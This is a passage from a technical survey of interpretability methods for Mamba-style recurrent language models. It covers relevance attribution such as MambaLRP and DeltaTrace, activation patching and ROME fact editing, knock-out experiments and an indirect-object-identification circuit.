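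$$R_{h_{t-1}\leftarrow h_t} = \frac{\bar A_t h_{t-1}}{h_t}\,R_{h_t}, \qquad R_{x_t\leftarrow h_t} = \frac{\bar B_t x_t}{h_t}\,R_{h_t}$$

In the three-token example used above for implicit attention, the last output is 1.0, the sum of 2.0 from the old state and −1.0 from token 3. One step further back, the 2.0 divides into 0.4 from token 1 and 1.6 from token 2. These values equal the implicit attention weights multiplied by the inputs, so the two methods agree within one scan. They differ between layers, where MambaLRP tracks each channel and its sign through the projections, while attention rollout averages the channels first.

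The drawback of the constants is that a token's score leaves out its effect on what the layer forgets. In the example, token 2 halves token 1's contribution, but token 2's score doesn't include that effect.

For the output gate, the team gives half the relevance to the scan's output $z_A$ and half to the gate $z_B$, by treating half of the product as a constant:

$$y = \tfrac12\, z_A z_B + \tfrac12\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}$$

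The LSTM argument for assigning all the relevance to the signal does not apply here, because Mamba's gate is a SiLU, which can be zero. But because the gate depends only on the residual vector at the current position, the half-and-half rule always sends half of the relevance that enters a block's output to that position, however heavily the block relied on its state.

These rules, and a similar fix for normalisation taken from work on transformers, need only a few code changes. The program marks the chosen factors as constants and then computes gradient × input as usual. On Mamba-130M with the fast kernels, this took 0.031 seconds per text, about the same as plain gradient × input. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients at 30 points between a blank input and the real one, took 0.97 seconds.

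Conservation is still only approximate because of the bias terms. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) adapted MambaLRP to VMamba, an image model with more bias terms. The sum of the relevance scores differed from the output by a median of 31 per cent in the smaller version of the model and 19 per cent in the larger one, compared with 82 and 86 per cent for gradient × input.

### How well MambaLRP ranks tokens

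Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models of three sizes on film reviews (SST-2), medical biographies labelled by occupation, sentence pairs (SNLI) and tweets labelled by emotion. They also used Vim-S, a Mamba image classifier. Like Ali and colleagues, they removed the most relevant tokens or pixels first, then repeated the test with the least relevant first. They tracked the predicted class's score and subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second. A random ranking scores about zero, and higher is better. These are the results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and Vim-S:

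| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | Sentence pairs | Tweets | Images (Vim-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
| Mamba-Attribution (implicit attention) | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 | 4.715 |

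MambaLRP also came first at the two smaller sizes, ahead of these methods as well as attention rollout and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Its lead over ordinary LRP was sometimes small, as on tweets at 1.4 billion parameters (5.397 against 5.199). The implicit attention baselines used only the matrix for the recurrence, and the team did not test the more accurate whole-block matrix.

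Most of the gain comes from the scan rule. On film reviews with Mamba-130M, the full method scored 1.978. The score fell to 1.943 without the SiLU rule, 1.721 without the gate rule, and 0.577 without the scan rule. The LSTM rule, which assigns all relevance at the output gate to the signal, scored 1.577, so on this test it was worse than using no gate rule.

MambaLRP did less well in an outside test by Pitorro and Treviso, which measured how well methods linked copied tokens to their originals. Its AUC was 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the averaged implicit attention maps reached 0.84. The maps had an advantage because they came from the layer where copying was most visible, but ALTI-Logit, which combines all layers, still scored 0.85. On translation, MambaLRP came closer than ALTI-Logit to the reference word alignments in all six comparisons, though people had made these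 alignments for only two of them and a program had generated the rest.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied such scores to a retrieval task. They hid the passkey 6300 in a long filler text that also mentioned a room 6300. The model completed the passkey correctly, but MambaLRP assigned the relevance to the room number. An accuracy test would count this as successful retrieval. Changing the room number and running the model again would show whether the answer depended on it, but the team does not report doing so.

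### DeltaTrace and the comparison of two runs

DeltaTrace, a method from Liang and colleagues, compares a run that includes the chosen tokens with a reference run in which end-of-sequence tokens replace them. It can account for forgetting because it lets the gates vary.

The backward pass resembles ordinary backpropagation, but uses the slope between the two runs instead of the gradient at one point. If the input to a SiLU is 0 in the reference run and 1 in the original, the slope is 0.73, and multiplying the slope by the change in input gives the exact change in output. For a product, the method multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's average over the two runs. If a gate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while its signal rises from 1 to 2, the product rises by 0.8. The method attributes 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 of this rise to the signal and 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 to the gate.

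Gated DeltaNet chains several products together at each token. With $\Delta$ for the original value minus the reference value, Liang and colleagues write the changes in its memory as

$$\Delta \tilde S_{t-1} = \alpha_t^{\text{orig}}\,\Delta S_{t-1} + S_{t-1}^{\text{ref}}\,\Delta\alpha_t$$

$$\Delta e_t = \Delta v_t - \Delta\tilde S_{t-1}\,k_t^{\text{orig}} - \tilde S_{t-1}^{\text{ref}}\,\Delta k_t$$

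$$\Delta(\beta_t e_t) = \beta_t^{\text{orig}}\,\Delta e_t + e_t^{\text{ref}}\,\Delta\beta_t$$

$$\Delta S_t = \Delta\tilde S_{t-1} + \Delta(\beta_t e_t)\,k_t^{\text{orig}\top} + (\beta_t e_t)^{\text{ref}}\,\Delta k_t^\top$$

As before, $\tilde S_{t-1}$ is the decayed state, $e_t$ is the error that the layer corrects and $\beta_t$ is the write strength. Each line is exact, but it assumes the factors change in a particular order. The method therefore repeats the calculation for the whole layer with the original and reference values swapped, and averages the two results.

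The backward pass splits the contribution assigned to an output between the query and the state. The state's share is added to the contribution from later states, and the total is divided among the previous state, the value, the key, the decay and the write strength. A token can therefore receive a negative score for erasing something useful, even if no later token reads the value it wrote. In the three-token example, token 2 gets 1.6 for its write and −0.4 for halving token 1's contribution. The total of 1.2 matches the change caused by replacing token 2.

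Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples of retrieval, variable tracking, multi-step questions and mathematics. On Qwen3-8B, a transformer, it scored best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks by RISE, the area under a deletion curve, and on 11 by MAS, which also measures whether the scores shrink in step with the model's output. On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, they compared it only with FlashTrace, which traces the sources of a whole response through the model. The table shows five of the 13 tasks. Recall is the percentage of annotated evidence found among the top-ranked tokens, except on HotpotQA, where it is the percentage of questions for which the method found every supporting fact.

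| Task on Qwen3.5-9B | Recall: FlashTrace / DeltaTrace | RISE (lower is better) | MAS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve values for 2 keys | 52.9 / 71.9 | 0.098 / 0.100 | 0.255 / 0.131 |
| Retrieve values for 8 keys | 10.7 / 14.6 | 0.370 / 0.403 | 0.439 / 0.589 |
| Follow a variable through 10 steps | 81.9 / 94.2 | 0.154 / 0.156 | 0.231 / 0.204 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3 / 95.8 | 0.215 / 0.147 | 0.313 / 0.237 |
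| MATH | – | 0.378 / 0.264 | 0.484 / 0.337 |

The HotpotQA result is striking but comes from only 48 questions. With eight keys, DeltaTrace found more of the annotated evidence but did worse on both deletion measures, so the two kinds of test can rank methods differently.

Each explanation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Explaining 16 examples on Qwen3-8B took 11.4 seconds in total and used 18.8 GB of memory at peak, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues don't report these figures for the hybrid. The extra memory grows in proportion to the text's length, because the method processes Gated DeltaNet in chunks of 64 tokens and keeps only the states at the chunk boundaries.

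### What deletion tests can establish

A good deletion score shows, for one particular replacement, that the model's output depends on the top-ranked tokens as a group. That is enough to rule out gradient × input on Mamba, but when two methods score closely, the choice of replacement can decide which one ranks higher. Kakati and Puhan's MambaLIFT also compares an image with a reference. It beat MambaLRP by 4.16 to 3.88 on the smaller VMamba when a greyish average colour replaced the deleted pixels, but its lead nearly disappeared when a blurred version of the image replaced them. Liang and colleagues' deletion test uses the same end-of-sequence token as DeltaTrace's reference run, so it measures the same change that DeltaTrace is designed to explain, and a different filler would be a harder test.

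Deletion is also a weak test of individual scores. If a prompt contains the passkey twice, removing one copy may not change the response, even though the model uses both. DeltaTrace's negative scores are largely untested, because the RISE curve does not count any rise in the response's probability after a deletion, and MAS and recall use only the positive scores.

Conservation does not fill this gap either. When Kakati and Puhan propagated relevance back through VMamba's decays using only the reference run's decay, instead of the average of both runs, the scores still added up exactly, but their ranking of pixels had a correlation of only 0.54 with the original ranking. One of four bugs they planted in their own code also left the sum intact.

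Kakati and Puhan then tested the scores against interventions inside the model. MambaLIFT attributed 30 per cent of the difference in class score to information carried forward in the recurrent state. When they stopped the state from carrying that information, the class score rose by 29 per cent of the same difference instead of falling. For very small changes, the relevance scores matched the effects of the interventions almost perfectly, so the mismatch comes from the size of the change and the way the parts interact. A relevance score can suggest which part of a model to examine, but measuring what that part does requires changing it and running the model again.

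## Factual recall in Mamba: patching, editing and blocking information

Given the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", a language model that has learned the fact predicts "basketball". Earlier studies had intervened inside transformers to learn how they recall such facts. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, repeated the main experiments on Mamba-2.8b, a 64-layer model and the largest in the original Mamba family. They also ran most of the experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size. They copied activations from one run to another, changed weights to insert false facts, and blocked information from passing between tokens.

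### Patching one fact

Activation patching compares three runs of the same model:

1. The clean run uses the prompt about Michael Jordan. The model predicts "basketball", and the researchers save its internal values.
2. The corrupted run replaces the subject with Pelé, and the prediction changes to "soccer".
3. The patched run uses the Pelé prompt again but replaces one internal value with the saved value from the clean run. Everything that depends on this value then changes too.

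The indirect effect (IE) is the share of the lost probability that the patch restores:

$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of "basketball". If it is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the patched run, the indirect effect is (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.4.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used an earlier version of this procedure, which they call causal tracing. They corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its embeddings. Sharma and colleagues swapped the subject instead, because noise can put a model into internal states that no real text would produce. Meng and colleagues also reported the restored probability without dividing it by the total loss, so the two papers' effect sizes are not directly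 comparable.

### Two sites with strong effects

Sharma and colleagues averaged the indirect effect over 400 facts from six relations, including capital cities, occupations and company headquarters. Patching the residual stream had a strong effect at two sites. One of these, the late site, is the last token of the prompt in the later layers. An effect there is unsurprising because the vector already contains most of what the model will use for its prediction.

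The early site is the last token of the subject, "Jordan" in the example, in the early and middle layers. The model processes this token before "professionally played", so the vector there can't depend on which fact is needed to complete the prompt. Restoring that vector still brings back the right answer. The vector may already contain facts about Jordan, including his sport, or it may only identify him, with the sport retrieved in later layers. Patching alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

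Up to layer 46, patching had a strong effect only at the subject's last token. After that layer, the effect there was negligible, while the effect at the prompt's last token jumped to 1. This shift was sharper than in Pythia.

Meng and colleagues had found the same two sites in the transformer GPT-2 XL. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single residual vector at the early site recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at the early site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, which mattered more at the late site. Sharma and colleagues found that MLP outputs in Pythia-2.8b also mattered at the early site but not the late one.

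Mamba has no MLPs, so they patched three parts of its block: the output $y$ of the recurrence, the output gate $g$, and the update $u$ that the layer adds to the residual stream,

$$u = W_o\,(y \odot g)$$

where $W_o$ is the final projection. They restored each part in ten neighbouring layers at a time. The recurrence's output had a strong effect at the late site, like attention in a transformer. The whole update had strong effects at both sites. The gate had more effect at the early site than at the late one, but its effect was very weak throughout. No component had a strong effect only at the early site, so Mamba has no direct counterpart to the transformer's MLPs in this experiment.

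Transformers also differ from one another in how they recall facts. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), in models based on Qwen, attention in the early layers contributes more at the subject's last token than the MLPs do. The difference between Mamba and Pythia may therefore not hold between recurrent models and transformers in general.

To find out what the early site depends on, Sharma and colleagues restored the residual vector but held one of three components at its corrupted values for the same token. Before about layer 27, holding any of them reduced the effect of the restored vector. The reduction was largest for the update, followed by the gate and then the recurrence. They conclude that the final projection $W_o$ is important for recall.

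That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Holding the update also blocks the gate and the recurrence, so we should expect it to do the most damage. Sharma and colleagues subtracted the separate effects of the gate and the recurrence from the effect of the update, and a strong early-site effect remained. But the gate and the recurrence multiply each other. Suppose both are 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either one alone gives a product of 0, while restoring both gives 4. The remaining effect could therefore come entirely from this multiplication rather than from $W_o$, which is the same matrix in every run.

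Sharma and colleagues suggest that the early site results from training models to predict text from left to right. The end of the subject's name is the first point at which the model can identify the subject, so it is a natural place to retrieve facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same site in models that learn to fill in masked tokens using text on both sides. A model can therefore develop an early site without left-to-right training, although that training may still be the reason in Mamba.

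### Inserting a false fact

Rank-one model editing (ROME), also from Meng and colleagues, treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory of key–value pairs. Here the key is a vector that enters the matrix and the value is the vector that comes out. Meng and colleagues applied the method to the second matrix of a transformer's MLP. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after about 50 short random prefixes, record the matrix's input at the subject's last token, and average these inputs to get the key $k_*$.
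2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty keeps its continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the edit changes little else about the subject.
3. Add a matrix to $W$ so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes how the inputs to $W$ vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse shifts the change towards directions in which other inputs vary little. If $C$ is the identity matrix and the key has length 1, the formula is the correction that Gated DeltaNet makes to its state at full write strength. ROME applies the correction once to a trained weight matrix, whereas Gated DeltaNet applies it to a temporary state at every token.

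Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to each of the three large projections in a Mamba block. They used the first 2,000 examples of CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert into a model, and measured three things:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- Generalisation repeats this comparison with paraphrased prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the correct answer remains more probable than the inserted one.

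The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which falls sharply if any of them is low. Scores of 100, 100 and 10 give an overall score of 25.

| Matrix | What it computes | Results of editing |
|---|---|---|
| $W_a$ | Channel values that enter the convolution | Poor generalisation in early layers |
| $W_g$ | Output gate | Sudden drops in efficacy and generalisation at some middle layers; lower overall score after layer 43 |
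| $W_o$ | Final update to the residual stream | Best overall score and generalisation, with competitive specificity; lower overall score after layer 43 |

Editing any of the three matrices gave high scores across a range of early and middle layers, but editing the final projection worked better than editing the gate. The gate had looked like the closest match to a transformer's MLP, because its effect was concentrated at the subject's last token and its output does not pass through the recurrence in the same layer.

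Sharma and colleagues relate this to the strong effect of the layer's update in the patching experiments. Another, simpler explanation is that ROME sets the output of the matrix it edits, and the output of $W_o$ goes straight into the residual stream. A change to $W_a$ must first pass through the convolution, the recurrence and the gate, while a change to $W_g$ has little effect in channels where the recurrence's output is near zero. $W_o$ would therefore be the easiest matrix to edit even if the facts were stored elsewhere.

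Because editing can insert a new fact into any of three matrices in many different layers, a successful edit doesn't show that the original fact was stored in the edited matrix. Sharma and colleagues also cite earlier work on transformers in which the best layers to edit were often not the ones that patching had identified.

The efficacy score is also a weak test. An edit counts as a success if the new answer has a probability of 2 per cent and the old one 1 per cent, even though the model may output something else. In its review of editing research, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that success can decline when researchers ask natural questions, let the model answer freely or make several edits in sequence.

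There is also evidence that editing a fact doesn't erase the old one. Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues, in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask over the edited weights of transformers. Applying it reversed 80 per cent of the edits used for training and more than 70 per cent of edits not used for training. Edits to different facts therefore seem to depend on a shared set of weights. It is an open question whether this is also true of Mamba, but high scores on CounterFact would not rule it out.

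Following Sharma and colleagues, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) adapted MEMIT, a method that spreads edits over several layers, to Mamba-2.8b. The further the inserted answer was from the original, the more the edit damaged the model's internal representations. The same happened in the transformer Llama 3.

### Approximating a relation with a linear map

Patching shows where information about the subject matters, but not how the model gets from the subject to the answer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a linear map could replace this part of the computation. If $z$ is the subject's residual vector at a middle layer and $F(z)$ is the model's final vector, the approximation is

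$$F(z) \approx \beta J z + b$$

The matrix $J$ is the average derivative of the model's computation over five examples of a relation, such as people and the sports they play. The Jacobian lens in Wang and Reid's work uses a similar average, but over general text instead of a single relation. The offset $b$ is also an average over the examples, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The researchers choose $\beta$, the layer and the rank of $J$ (how many independent directions it keeps) by trying different settings.

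Here, a map is faithful to the extent that it retrieves the right answers when it replaces the model's computation. Faithfulness exceeded 50 per cent for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. It was low in both models for relations with many possible answers.

The similar counts suggest that both architectures retrieve some facts in a simple way. They don't show that the models use the same method for the other 15 or 16 relations, where the linear map failed. The 50 per cent threshold is also easier to reach for relations with few possible answers, because guessing succeeds more often.

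### Why blocking a single link failed

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) ran knock-out experiments on the transformers GPT-2 and GPT-J. To block the link between two tokens, they set its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They blocked links to the last token in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

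Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. After further experiments, Geva and colleagues arrived at a three-step account. Early MLPs add facts about the subject at its last token, information about the relation moves to the prompt's last token, and attention then retrieves the relevant fact from the subject.

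Mamba has no attention scores to block, but the implicit attention matrix separates the recurrence's output into contributions from earlier positions. Sharma and colleagues subtracted the contribution of position $k$ from the output at a later position $t$, but Mamba-2.8b could often still use the token at $k$, both in copying tasks and when recalling facts.

The short convolution was responsible. In one channel, with $m_i$ for the value at position $i$ before the convolution and $w_j$ for the filter's weights, the recurrence's input is

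$$x_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j\, m_{i-j}\Big)$$

Information from token $k$ enters $x_k$, $x_{k+1}$, $x_{k+2}$ and $x_{k+3}$. Subtracting $\tilde a_{t,k}\,x_k$, the contribution of position $k$ in the implicit attention matrix, removes only one of these four routes. Suppose the filter averages the current and previous values, and three tokens have the values 2, 0 and 0. The averages before SiLU are 1, 1 and 0. If we block position 1 from reaching position 3, position 2 still passes on SiLU(1) = 0.73, all of which came from token 1.

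Removing the other routes requires knowing how much of each $x$ came from token $k$, and SiLU makes this ambiguous, as it does for the LaTIM maps.

Sharma and colleagues therefore blocked a token's information from reaching any later token. They replaced its value before the convolution with the average value from 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in windows of ten layers. This closes all four routes at once, but it also changes the recurrence's output at the token itself. They measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer on 700 facts:

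- Blocking the relation's tokens in the early and middle layers lowered the probability by up to 50 per cent.
- Blocking the whole subject had a large effect in the early layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48.
- Blocking only the subject's last token had its largest early effect around layers 20 and 21. By then, the model seems to need the complete subject at that position.

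The later effect was weaker with only the subject's last token blocked than with the whole subject blocked. In "Eiffel Tower", for instance, the tokens before "Tower" identify the subject better than "Tower" does and can pass information on separately.

These results broadly fit the account of factual recall in transformers, in which the model first collects information about the subject and later moves it towards the answer. But they can't show that the information goes directly to the prompt's last token, because the intervention also changes every token in between.

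### A knock-out for Mamba and Mamba-2

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to blocking individual links between tokens. They calculated the recurrence's implicit attention matrix and set the entry for the chosen pair of tokens to zero in every channel of the layer. For Mamba-2, they rewrote the layer to build this matrix explicitly, which the fast implementation avoids.

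The experiments used 672 CounterFact facts that all the compared models recalled correctly, and blocked links to the prompt's last token in windows of nine layers. The models included three sizes each of Mamba and Mamba-2, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and several transformers.

| Source of the blocked information | GPT-2 | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large drop in later-middle layers | Large drop in later-middle layers | Large drop in later-middle layers |
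| Relation | Large drop in early layers, then less effect | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect |
| First token | Strong effect | Little effect | Little effect |

The result for the subject agrees well with the earlier experiments. Endy and colleagues found the greatest sensitivity about 70 per cent of the way through the network. Sharma and colleagues' layers 43 to 48 of 64 are 67 to 75 per cent of the way through, and their change from the early to the late site also falls in that range. Blocking one link, blocking all of a token's later links and patching the residual stream all point to similar layers.

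The relation results are harder to reconcile. Sharma and colleagues found that Mamba relied on information from the relation's tokens in its early and middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found a dependence only in later layers. The two experiments block different things. Mamba may first combine information among the relation's own tokens and pass it to the last token later, in which case only Sharma and colleagues' method would detect the first stage. This would explain both results, but neither team tested it.

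Mamba and Mamba-2 differ most when the knock-out stops the last token from contributing to its own output. In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, blocking this contribution near the end of the network raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. Blocking it in the last layer alone was enough. Endy and colleagues call the result surprising and leave it for future work.

The model may not have recalled the fact any better. It already answered all the test questions correctly, so the right token started with the highest logit, and anything that widened the gaps between logits would raise that token's probability. With two candidates, a lead of 1 gives the leading token a probability of 73 per cent, and a lead of 5 gives it 99 per cent. If the last layer normally makes the model less confident, removing part of its output could widen the gaps without adding any information.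 Repeating the test on questions the model gets wrong would help to check this.

Endy and colleagues also tested which channels carry the subject's information. They sorted the channels by the learned part of their decay and compared the slowest-decaying third with the fastest-decaying third. Blocking only the slow channels had almost the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking only the fast ones had little or no effect. Part of this result follows from the definition, because a channel that decays quickly can't carry much information across several tokens. The test is still useful because the actual decay also depends on the step size at each token, which the sorting ignores.

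### Whether the new knock-out closes the leak

Endy and colleagues acknowledge Sharma and colleagues' concern about the convolution and respond that a straightforward implementation of the intervention reproduces the patterns known from transformers. This shows that the intervention affects the model in a meaningful way, but not that it blocks all direct information between the chosen tokens.

Setting an entry of the recurrence's matrix to zero can't block all the information from the subject, because it acts after the convolution. In "Beats Music is owned by", if each word is one token, the convolution at "by" covers that word and the three before it, including "Music". Even with both subject tokens blocked, part of the subject enters the recurrence at "by" in every layer, and more of it arrives through "is" and "owned". Mamba-2 has the same problem because it also has a short convolution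 before its recurrence. In their discussion of limitations, Endy and colleagues list convolution among the operations that act on each token independently, but it mixes neighbouring tokens.

Blocking a whole subject reduces the leak because it also blocks most of the positions that contain the subject's tokens. The remaining leak passes through the three positions after the subject. The leak matters more when the blocked token is close to the last token, as relation tokens usually are.

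The size of a drop also means something different in the two architectures. When researchers block a token in a transformer, the softmax increases the weights of the others. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. In Mamba, the remaining weights stay the same, so the total shrinks, and the blocked token still affects the decay. A larger drop in Mamba than in GPT-2 would therefore not by itself show that Mamba depends more on that link.

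Endy and colleagues' method is still informative when blocking a link lowers the probability of the right answer, because the model must have been using information that passed through that part of the recurrence. When blocking has no effect, the link may be unimportant, or the same information may have arrived through the convolution. Wolf and colleagues' whole-block matrix might improve the method, because researchers could use it to remove a token's contribution through all four routes. Sharma and colleagues' copying task would be a good test of such a method, since it first exposed the leak.

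## A circuit for identifying the indirect object in Mamba

The factual recall experiments show which layers and tokens matter, but not how the layers work together to produce an answer. Circuit discovery tries to explain this for one task at a time. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso made the first such attempt on Mamba in a 2024 ICML workshop paper. They chose mamba-370m because it was the smallest Mamba model that did well on their task, with about 96 per cent accuracy.

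### The task and the graph

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and continues with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right next word is "Lucas", the one friend who isn't giving the necklace. A model can solve the task by collecting all the names, dropping any that appear twice, and outputting the one that remains. The LessWrong post *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…* recounts that researchers had proposed this procedure for the transformer GPT-2 small, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they had also traced the behaviour to a network of 26 attention heads.

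The original task used two names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use three because they found the two-name version so easy that its results were misleading. They pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. Some corruptions replace Lucas with a new name, which becomes the answer. Others change who gives the necklace, so if Lauren and Lucas give it, the answer becomes Isaac.

To measure the effect of a patch, they take the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, written $d$, and rescale it much as Sharma and colleagues rescaled probabilities:

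$$m = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{\left|d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}\right|}$$

A score of 1 means the patched model behaves as the unpatched model does on the clean prompt, and 0 means it behaves as the unpatched model does on the corrupted one.

A circuit also needs nodes and edges. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, but Mamba has neither. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use whole layers instead. The input to layer $j$ is the token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, so each term in that sum can serve as an edge. To patch the edge from layer $i$ to layer $j$, they swap one term:

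$$z^{j} \leftarrow z^{j} - u^{i} + u^{i}_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $u^i$ is what layer $i$ adds to the residual stream. Only layer $j$ receives the changed input. The graph has 50 nodes (the embedding, 48 layers and the final output) and 1,225 edges.

This construction works for any model with an additive residual stream, but it is coarse. A node in Mamba's circuit is a full layer with 2,048 channels, a convolution, a recurrence and a gate, whereas a node in GPT-2's circuit is just one of 144 heads. Finding that a Mamba layer matters therefore leaves most of its computation unexplained.

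### The evidence for layer 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first patched the input of one layer at one token position at a time. The score changed most at layers 0 and 39. Then they removed whole layers by setting their outputs to zero. The intact model gives the right name 83 per cent of the total probability it assigns to four candidate names, and this share collapsed when they removed layer 0 or layer 39. Most other layers were dispensable. They could delete about half of the network with little loss of accuracy by repeatedly removing the layer whose removal did the least harm. The same was true of GPT-2 small.

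Neither test distinguishes a layer that moves information between tokens from one that processes each token in place. A third experiment searches for the layers that must do token mixing:

1. In every layer and at every position, replace the values entering the convolution with values from the corrupted run, which also corrupts what enters the recurrence.
2. Restore the one layer that improves accuracy most.
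3. Repeat step 2 until accuracy reaches about 90 per cent.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran this search separately for each combination of template and corruption. Every resulting set included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was absent from 82 per cent of the sets. They conclude that layer 0 usually operates in place.

The intervention removes token mixing, but it also replaces what each position contributes to its own output through the convolution and recurrence, leaving only the gate's input clean. If the model can still solve the task with layer 0 in this condition, whatever it needs from layer 0's main path is probably common to the clean and corrupted prompts. That would also explain why deleting the layer is so harmful. The search is greedy, so it finds one sufficient set for each case, and others may exist.

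Layer 39 is about 81 per cent of the way through the network. Sunku Mohan and colleagues place their entropy bottleneck at a similar relative depth, but they used a different measure and did not study this task.

### Names move one position forward

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared each token's write with the recurrent state at other positions to see what layer 39 stores. The writes that persisted longest came one token after each name, at the comma or the "and". Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution had moved the names forward.

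Patching the convolution one filter position at a time showed that layer 39's convolution copies the name into the next position, and the recurrence stores it from there. The important input at the comma was the vector one place back, where the name is. If an earlier layer had moved the name, the important input would have been the comma's own vector. For names of several tokens, the strong write comes after the first token.

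Patching the recurrent state had an effect from the position after the changed name up to the last token of the prompt. Patching what layer 39 adds to the residual stream had an effect only at the last position. Layer 39 thus carries the names through the second sentence in its state and writes the information needed for the prediction at the last position.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not know why the shift happens. *Mamba-3 Part 1* traces the short convolution partly to a "shift SSM" in an earlier model, H3, so moving content by one token is close to the convolution's intended purpose. Mamba-3 drops the separate convolution, and its developers suspect that changes to the recurrence do a similar job. A researcher repeating the experiment on Mamba-3 would have to look for the shift inside the recurrence.

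### Swapping one name for another

If layer 39 stores names in a simple form, it should be possible to overwrite them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso recorded the input to layer 39's recurrence one token after each name and averaged 50 to 100 recordings for every combination of name and position. They then tried two edits. One replaced the input with the average for another name. The other subtracted the average for the current name and added the average for the new one:

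$$x \leftarrow x - \bar x_{\text{old name}} + \bar x_{\text{new name}}$$

Replacing the vector worked adequately. Subtracting the old name's representation and adding the new one's made the new name's logit higher than the old one's in more than 95 per cent of cases. This edit preserves whatever else the vector contains, so its success suggests that the name is one additive part of the representation. However, the test only compares the two names, so the new one need not be the model's top prediction.

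Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable. For example, an average for "John" as the first name could replace "Mary" as the third. Averages from the fourth and fifth positions, where names from the first sentence are repeated in the second, were much less compatible with those from the first three.

The convolution in layer 39 can't produce this difference from neighbouring words alone. In mamba-370m it covers only the current token and the two before it. The first three names are followed by different tokens (a comma, "and" and a verb), yet their representations are interchangeable. In one of the templates, the second and fourth names even have the same neighbours, a comma before and "and" after. Some earlier layer must therefore move information between the sentences and mark the repeated names. Layer 15 is the obvious candidate, because it was the only other layer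 in every set from the search, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not test what it does.

### Scoring every edge at once

Patching all 1,225 edges takes 1,225 runs for each pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced for transformers, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

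1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every layer's output.
2. Run the clean prompt, save the outputs again and compute the metric $m$.
3. Propagate gradients back from $m$ to the input of every layer.
4. For each edge, multiply the change in the earlier layer's output by the gradient at the later layer's input, and add up the products:

$$\text{score}(i \to j) = \sum_t \left(u^{i}_{t,\text{corrupted}} - u^{i}_t\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z^{j}_t}$$

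5. Sort the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the largest. An edge that helps the task usually has a negative score, because corrupting it lowers $m$.

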